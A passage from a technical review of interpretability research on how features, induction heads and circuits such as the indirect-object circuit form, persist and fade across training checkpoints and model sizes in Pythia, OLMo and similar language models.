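### Small and large models

A history of the Pythia models from 2024 suggests that small networks take longer to settle. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, compared each layer's activations at checkpoint c with those at the end of training, using

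similarity = ‖A_cᵀ·A_end‖² / (‖A_cᵀ·A_c‖·‖A_endᵀ·A_end‖)

where each row of A holds a layer's output on one token, after subtracting the average. Identical activations score 1, and so do activations that differ only by a rotation or an overall change of scale.

After 20% of training, the average similarity to the final state was 0.8 for MLPs and 0.7 for attention in Pythia-2.8B, but around 0.5 in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. By then, Pythia-2.8B had seen about 21 tokens per parameter and Pythia-160M had seen 375. So Pythia-2.8B resembled its final state at the compute-optimal point, while Pythia-160M was still far from its final state even when heavily overtrained.

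The comparison is fairer than it may seem, because every model had processed only a fifth of its training text by then. But the smaller models also trained at higher learning rates. Pythia-160M's peak rate was nearly four times that of Pythia-2.8B, which could by itself make its activations change more. Diehl Martinez and colleagues found a different correlate, the share of available dimensions that a layer's weights use. This share kept falling in the small models but settled early in the large ones. They report only a correlation between this pattern and saturation, the tendency of small models to get worse late in training.

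The number of dimensions that activations use also changes in phases. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured this in Pythia and OLMo models. They applied the formula that Jha and Reagen call soft rank to the vector from which the model predicts the next token. The rank collapsed during the learning-rate warm-up, then grew two- to threefold while predictions increasingly resembled n-gram statistics. Later it shrank again, and the models got better at questions that depend on longer contexts.

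The first phase may be largely an effect of the warm-up. In Pythia-160M, the warm-up lasts until about 19 tokens per parameter, so a checkpoint near the compute-optimal ratio could still have a collapsed geometry that a short run trained to completion would no longer have. The later phases may also repeat. Li and colleagues saw possible signs of another expansion and contraction late in the training of OLMo-2-7B, far beyond 20 tokens per parameter.

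A direction can have high variance without being important. When Li and colleagues removed the 10 highest-variance directions from Pythia-1B, its accuracy on science questions went from 84% to 85%. Accuracy fell to 23% when they kept only those 10. A change in rank therefore shows that the activations have been rearranged, but not that the model has gained or lost the features it needs.

The pattern across the layers of finished models is more stable. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) covers eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In all eight, the updates that layers add to the residual stream use the most dimensions in the middle of the network. In seven, the updates use fewer dimensions and get much larger towards the end. All eight models are heavily overtrained, so the result shows that the pattern is consistent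 across sizes, but not whether a compute-optimal model would have it.

In an older study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes to detect more than 100 features in seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe used between 1 and 256 neurons. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature. Some features, such as facts about people, had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Others seemed to split, so that a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

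Gurnee and colleagues explain part of the difference between small and large models with the quanta model, in which larger models learn rarer skills. But the token-to-parameter ratio falls from about 4,300 in their smallest model to 43 in their largest, so the differences could also come from the larger models being trained less relative to their size. The effect of removing a neuron is just as hard to interpret. Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in Pythia-70M, but only 0.2% in Pythia-6.9B. The larger model can spread the same function across over 40 times as many neurons, but the smaller one may also be more sensitive to damage because it was trained for much longer relative to its size.

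The features that hardly changed are more informative. Parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" were spread across similar numbers of neurons in models of every size. Unless their effects cancelled out, neither model size nor the amount of training made much difference to this spread. These models were all overtrained, but the result makes parts of speech and compound words good candidates for a test that includes models trained on 20 tokens per parameter or fewer.

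## Circuits followed across checkpoints and model sizes

A model can keep a feature but change how it uses it, so finding the same feature later doesn't show that the circuit survived. The most direct evidence suggests that circuits often do survive. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four simple tasks through the 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training. They measured performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion.

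In one task the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Another tested subject-verb agreement, and a third tested whether the model chose a pronoun that matched a name. The fourth, indirect-object identification, has the best-understood circuit.

### The indirect-object task and its circuit

Tigges and colleagues used the same name-completion task as Sun and Toneva, in which the correct word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

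They paired every sentence with a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". Swapping the value on one connection for its value in the corrupted version shows how much that connection matters. Doing this for every connection at every checkpoint would take far too long, so they estimated all the effects at once:

score = (a′ − a)·g

Here a is the value a connection carries on the normal sentence, and a′ is its value on the corrupted one. The gradient g is how quickly performance changes with that value, averaged over several points between the two inputs. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried their corrupted values. The search stopped at 5% of the model's connections.

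This gives a list of parts but no explanation of what they do. To get one, Tigges and colleagues used path patching. They replaced one head's output with its corrupted value, let the change reach only certain later heads, and measured the effect on the answer. In the finished Pythia-160M they found the following steps, where 4.6 means head 6 in layer 4, counting from zero:

1. At "went", a previous-token head (2.6) records that the token before was "John".
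2. At the second "John", induction heads (4.6, 4.11 and 5.0) use this record to detect that the name has occurred before.
3. At the final "to", "S-inhibition" heads (6.6, 7.2 and 7.9) collect that information and steer later heads away from the repeated name, which is the subject, S.
4. "Name-mover" heads (8.2, 8.10, 9.4 and 10.7) attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
5. A copy-suppression head (8.9) lowers the score of "John", which is already a likely answer and has appeared twice.

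Other researchers had earlier found a similar circuit in GPT-2 Small, but in that model the copy-suppression heads lower the score of the correct name, which hurts performance. The same kind of head can therefore push the answer in opposite directions in different models.

### What stayed the same and what moved

Models of different sizes learned each task after similar numbers of tokens. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning, and on the indirect-object task the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned no faster than Pythia-160M. The heads also emerged at similar points in training, with induction heads appearing soon after 2 billion tokens in most models and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the rise in performance.

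Individual heads didn't keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began copying names after 4 billion tokens, abruptly stopped at 30 billion, and is an induction head in the final circuit. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Near the end of training, head 11.0 replaced head 5.9 as the main successor head. The model's performance on the tasks stayed level throughout.

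To check whether the algorithm had survived these changes, Tigges and colleagues calculated three percentages at successive checkpoints:

- how much of all heads' direct effect on the answer comes from name-mover and copy-suppression heads
- how much of the effect on name-mover heads comes from S-inhibition heads
- how much of the effect on S-inhibition heads comes from induction heads and duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated tokens directly

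All three stayed fairly level in the four models tested, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and the first was above 70%. The circuits differed slightly between sizes because Pythia-160M, unlike the larger models, has no duplicate-token heads.

The third percentage is the least convincing, because a head only had to score above average for a behaviour to count as an induction or duplicate-token head. Tigges and colleagues also started measuring late, once every type of head was in the circuit, and their plots start between 20 and 30 billion tokens. For Pythia-160M that is at least 125 tokens per parameter, counting embeddings, so the stability of its algorithm is not evidence about a compute-optimal model.

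Pythia-2.8B is more useful here because it reaches 20 tokens per parameter after 56 billion tokens, well inside the measured range, and finishes training at 107 tokens per parameter. The algorithm looks the same at both points. This is good evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay the same from the compute-optimal ratio to about five times that ratio, although the learning rate hadn't been annealed at the earlier checkpoint.

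The components in a circuit were less stable than the algorithm it carried out. Tigges and colleagues compared two circuits by dividing the number of components in both by the number in either. Larger models generally had steadier circuits, but the pronoun circuit sometimes changed considerably even late in training.

Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.9 for the task about years, 0.72 for the indirect-object and agreement tasks, and 0.6 for pronouns. With five models, only the first correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in tokens per parameter as Pythia models grow probably doesn't explain the larger circuits. OpenAI's sparse models had larger circuits after more training, and a more sensitive model would need more components to keep 80% of its performance. Both effects would make circuits larger in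 the smallest, most overtrained Pythia models, but those models tended to have smaller circuits.

### When induction heads form in a compute-optimal model

Tigges and colleagues cite earlier work that found induction heads form after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters trains on 2 billion tokens and one with 250 million trains on 5 billion. A compute-optimal model with fewer than 100 million parameters would therefore stop training before or while its induction heads formed.

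| Model | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Induction heads form (2–5 billion tokens) | Name-mover heads form (2–8 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3.2 billion | 13–31 per parameter | 13–50 per parameter |
| Pythia-410M | 8.2 billion | 5–12 | 5–20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28 billion | 1.4–3.6 | 1.4–5.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 56 billion | 0.7–1.8 | 0.7–2.9 |

These ratios include embedding parameters. Head 4.6 in Pythia-160M started copying names at about 25 tokens per parameter, so a researcher who stopped at 20 would have missed that role.

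However, the Pythia models were all trained with the same batch size, so it is again unclear whether the timing depends on the number of tokens or the number of training steps. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, separated the two by varying the batch size and the context size, the number of tokens in each training sequence. To detect induction heads, they gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each head, during the repeat, attended to the token that had followed the current token in the first copy.

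They found that the number of tokens needed before the heads start to form is

N = 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences per step and C is the context size. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Neither tokens nor steps alone determine the timing. Larger batches mean fewer steps but more tokens before the heads appear.

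For Pythia, which trains on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1, or about 820 million tokens. The last column below shows the model size at which that number of tokens is exactly 20 per parameter.

| Sequences per step × context size | Tokens before heads start to form | Model size at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 1,024 | 46 million | 2.3 million |
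| 128 × 1,024 | 170 million | 8.5 million |
| 512 × 1,024 | 407 million | 20 million |
| 1,024 × 2,048 (Pythia) | 820 million | 41 million |

The formula predicts when a head's score begins to rise, but the head takes longer to mature, which partly explains why the Pythia figure is lower than 2 to 5 billion tokens. If that delay were the same multiple at every batch size, heads trained with the smallest batch in the table would be mature after about 110 to 280 million tokens. The threshold of 100 to 250 million parameters would then drop to 6 to 14 million.

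So the original threshold is mostly a result of Pythia's large batches. With those batches, a compute-optimal run of Pythia-14M would last only about 134 steps, which is an unrealistic way to train a small model. With suitably small batches, most compute-optimal models with at least two layers and more than roughly 10 million parameters should have induction heads.

Aoyama and colleagues' experiments support this directly. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, or 20, 8 and 3 tokens per parameter, counting embeddings. Induction heads formed at all three sizes, but not with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. The heads were weaker at the end of training when batches were large. An undertrained model can therefore have induction heads that aren't fully developed.

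The formula predicts that induction heads start forming in Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model at about 480 million tokens, or 7 per parameter. A compute-optimal version would very likely have them too. Anthropic's one-layer model can't be expected to form them, however long it is trained, because the usual mechanism needs two attention layers.

The formula covers only induction heads. Name-mover and successor heads may also form earlier with smaller batches, but nobody has fitted a similar formula for them.

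### Components reused across examples

The Pythia results describe a circuit's average behavior over a set of sentences, but a model might use different components on different sentences. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for such variation in six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice science questions and the indirect-object task.

For each example, they ranked all the attention heads and MLPs by estimated effect on the right answer and kept the top few percent. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least a chosen share of these example circuits. They then calculated three quantities:

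reuse = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

The second formula compares the circuit with random components of the same number and type, because removing any large part of a network does some damage.

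They first studied five finished Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. When they selected the top 10% of components in each example and built each task's circuit from those found in at least half the examples, median reuse was 89%. But the specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points, so removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The circuits shared many MLPs, which probably do general work that every task needs. Circuits of individual neurons had a specificity gap of 29 points, but their median reuse was only 4%.

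The choice of method also had a large effect. Li and Subramani ranked components with the gradient method that Tigges and colleagues used and with relevance patching, a newer method that changes how the gradient passes through the network. On the same example, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.36. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, where 1 means identical. With the gradient method alone, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. A comparison of short and long training has to use one method throughout, and even then the result may not hold for another method.

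### Reuse during the training of OLMo-2-1B

Li and Subramani also measured reuse at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, using the gradient method. Here a component counted as part of a task's circuit only if it appeared in at least 95% of the examples. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. That period ends at about 22 tokens per parameter, counting embeddings, which is close to the compute-optimal ratio. Reuse then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens (51 to 270 tokens per parameter).

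The model has 272 heads and MLPs, and an example's circuit contains about 27 of them. Early in training, 12 to 18 of those typically belonged to the task's circuit. Later, on the indirect-object task, only five to seven did, or between 19% and 26%.

High reuse in a compute-optimal model may reflect a missing mechanism rather than more consistent circuits than an overtrained model has. Accuracy on addition, the science questions and a multiple-choice task about colours was near chance for most of training. A model that can't do a task may treat all its examples in the same crude way, which would make the same components look important every time.

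The indirect-object task is a better case because, from 9 billion tokens onwards, removing its circuit did much more harm than removing random components. Long training doesn't inevitably lead to low reuse on this task. The five finished models, also trained far past the compute-optimal ratio, averaged 38.5% reuse when a component had to appear in every example.

Annealing produced a more abrupt change. OLMo-2-1B's developers annealed the model on about 51 billion tokens of selected text, and Li and Subramani examined two such runs. The necessity of a large indirect-object circuit, built from the top 30% of components, fell from 50% to 70% before annealing to 9% to 13% afterwards. At face value, the model had largely stopped depending on the circuit.

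But necessity also falls when random removals become more harmful. Suppose a model's accuracy drops from 100% to 20% without the circuit and to 80% without random components. Necessity is then 60%. If annealing makes the network more sensitive, so that removing random components lowers accuracy to 30%, necessity drops to 10% even though removing the circuit does as much harm as before. Li and Subramani report that this model is indeed sensitive to random removals. On the colour task, removing random components after annealing lowered accuracy from above 90% to between 38% and 63%.

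The annealing runs changed the learning rate and the data together, so their effects on circuits can't be separated. Accuracy on the colour task rose from 38% to as much as 98% during annealing, probably because the selected text resembled such tasks. This makes the new data a plausible cause of new circuits. Either way, a circuit study of the last checkpoint before annealing could describe the released model poorly.

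### Differences between seeds

Some of the variation between models is unrelated to training length. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs for each of five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, making 50 runs with the originals. Each new run has its own starting parameters and order of training text.

The runs went through much the same phases. Performance began to improve around step 1,000, and the linguistic information that probes could read from the activations increased quickly until about step 10,000. The probes' scores over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between model sizes. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it may seem, because curves that rise at about the same step will correlate highly even if they differ in detail.

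Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were outliers in which loss suddenly spiked and accuracy dropped. A laboratory that trained one short and one long model of this size would have a fair chance of getting such an outlier and mistaking its oddities for an effect of training length.

Ordinary runs also disagreed on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Perhaps the models relied on the same simple word statistics at first and later developed different ways of answering. If so, the early peak in reuse in OLMo-2-1B may have a similar explanation, although reuse is measured between examples within one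 model rather than between models.

Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds per size. These heads typically emerged between steps 512 and 2,000, or after roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens. That is 77 to 300 tokens per parameter for Pythia-14M, but only 3 to 10 for Pythia-410M. The timing therefore tracks the number of tokens or steps much more closely than the ratio of tokens to parameters. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their strongest heads attended more to the previous token.

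The heads' position was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, for example, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only attention patterns, without removing any heads, and had just three checkpoints after step 1,000. The experiment is therefore good evidence of when this attention pattern appears, but it can't show whether the heads kept the same function for the rest of training.

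These differences are another reason to compare training lengths by branching from a single run.

### How heads specialise

Researchers can classify heads by function only if they already know which functions to look for. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked heads without naming their functions in advance. They measured how precisely training had fixed each head's weights in two-layer transformers with no MLPs.

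Let V(ε) be the volume of settings of one head's weights, close to the trained ones, that change the loss by less than ε. The head's local learning coefficient is

λ = −log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

as ε approaches zero. If halving the tolerance halves the volume, λ is 1. If it cuts the volume to an eighth, λ is 3. A higher coefficient means that the weights need a more exact description to give the same loss.

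Computing these volumes exactly is impractical, so Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient by sampling nearby weights and measuring the average rise in loss. The estimate assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true partway through. Wang and colleagues trust its ranking of heads more than its exact values.

All the heads had similar coefficients early in training, but these later diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped heads by how their coefficients changed over training, the groups matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction heads, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many common token sequences.

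Some heads also changed function. At step 8,500, most heads in both layers, including heads that later became previous-token or induction heads, helped predict simple sequences. By step 50,000, one first-layer head no longer helped predict some of its earlier sequences and was helping a second-layer head match closing brackets. When Wang and colleagues disrupted the input from first-layer heads, the second-layer head got worse at closing nested brackets but could still close simple ones.

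These models are very small and have an unusual architecture, but head 4.6 and others like it plausibly develop in the same way. They first learn something simple and useful, then change function later in training, once there are other heads they can work with. An accurate description of a head's function after a short training run could therefore be wrong after a long one.

### Mechanisms that fade

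A mechanism can seem to disappear when other heads have taken over its function. In Wang and colleagues' models, second-layer heads began predicting some of the sequences that first-layer heads had stopped predicting. The model could still predict those sequences, so a study of the whole network would have found no loss.

Successor heads are a less clear case. In the circuits for the task about years, Tigges and colleagues found that total successor behaviour eventually declined in the Pythia models, while performance on the task did not. They suggest that fewer heads may have been contributing, each with more influence on the answer. MLPs may also have taken over part of the task, since earlier work found that they matter for it too. Nobody has tested either explanation. An overtrained model could therefore have weaker successor heads than a compute-optimal one and complete the years just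 as well.

Sometimes the ability itself declines, as when Pythia-70M got worse at subject-verb agreement towards the end of training. In the runs van der Wal and colleagues studied, benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, with the largest drops in the smallest models. The decline started at about 1,500 tokens per parameter for Pythia-14M and about 130 for Pythia-160M. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute it to small models' vectors having too few dimensions for the large output table.

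In the cases seen so far, mechanisms fade well after the compute-optimal point, and the fading is most severe in small models. A mechanism missing from the finished Pythia-70M could have been present a tenth of the way through training. The evidence is limited because few studies have followed a declining mechanism to see what replaced it.

### Different levels of sameness

Tigges and colleagues conclude that circuits are mostly stable, while Li and Subramani find that they become less consistent. These results are compatible because Tigges and colleagues looked for the same functions at different checkpoints, even if different heads performed them, whereas Li and Subramani looked for the same components in different examples at a single checkpoint.

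Measured reuse could fall during training while a model's algorithm stayed the same. For example, a model might rely on one name-mover head early in training and later have four, using two of them on any given sentence, depending on the names. Name-movers could account for most of the effect on the answer at every checkpoint, so the algorithm would look stable. But none of the four would appear in as many as 95% of the examples, so measured reuse would be low.

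Component circuits are not very specific to their tasks, which weakens one part of the evidence that circuits stay stable across checkpoints. If the same MLPs rank highly for almost every task, circuits from two checkpoints will overlap even when the task-specific mechanism has changed. The overlap that Tigges and colleagues measured between checkpoints may partly reflect these general-purpose MLPs. Their tests of the indirect-object algorithm are less affected by this problem, because they check what particular heads do and which later heads they affect.

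The results are hardest to reconcile at the end of training. The indirect-object algorithm stayed stable in the Pythia models as the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak, but the necessity of the corresponding circuit in OLMo-2-1B collapsed during annealing. The difference could come from the selected data, from greater sensitivity to removing any components, or from the two studies measuring different quantities. Measuring Tigges and colleagues' three percentages in OLMo-2-1B before and after annealing would show whether the algorithm itself had changed.
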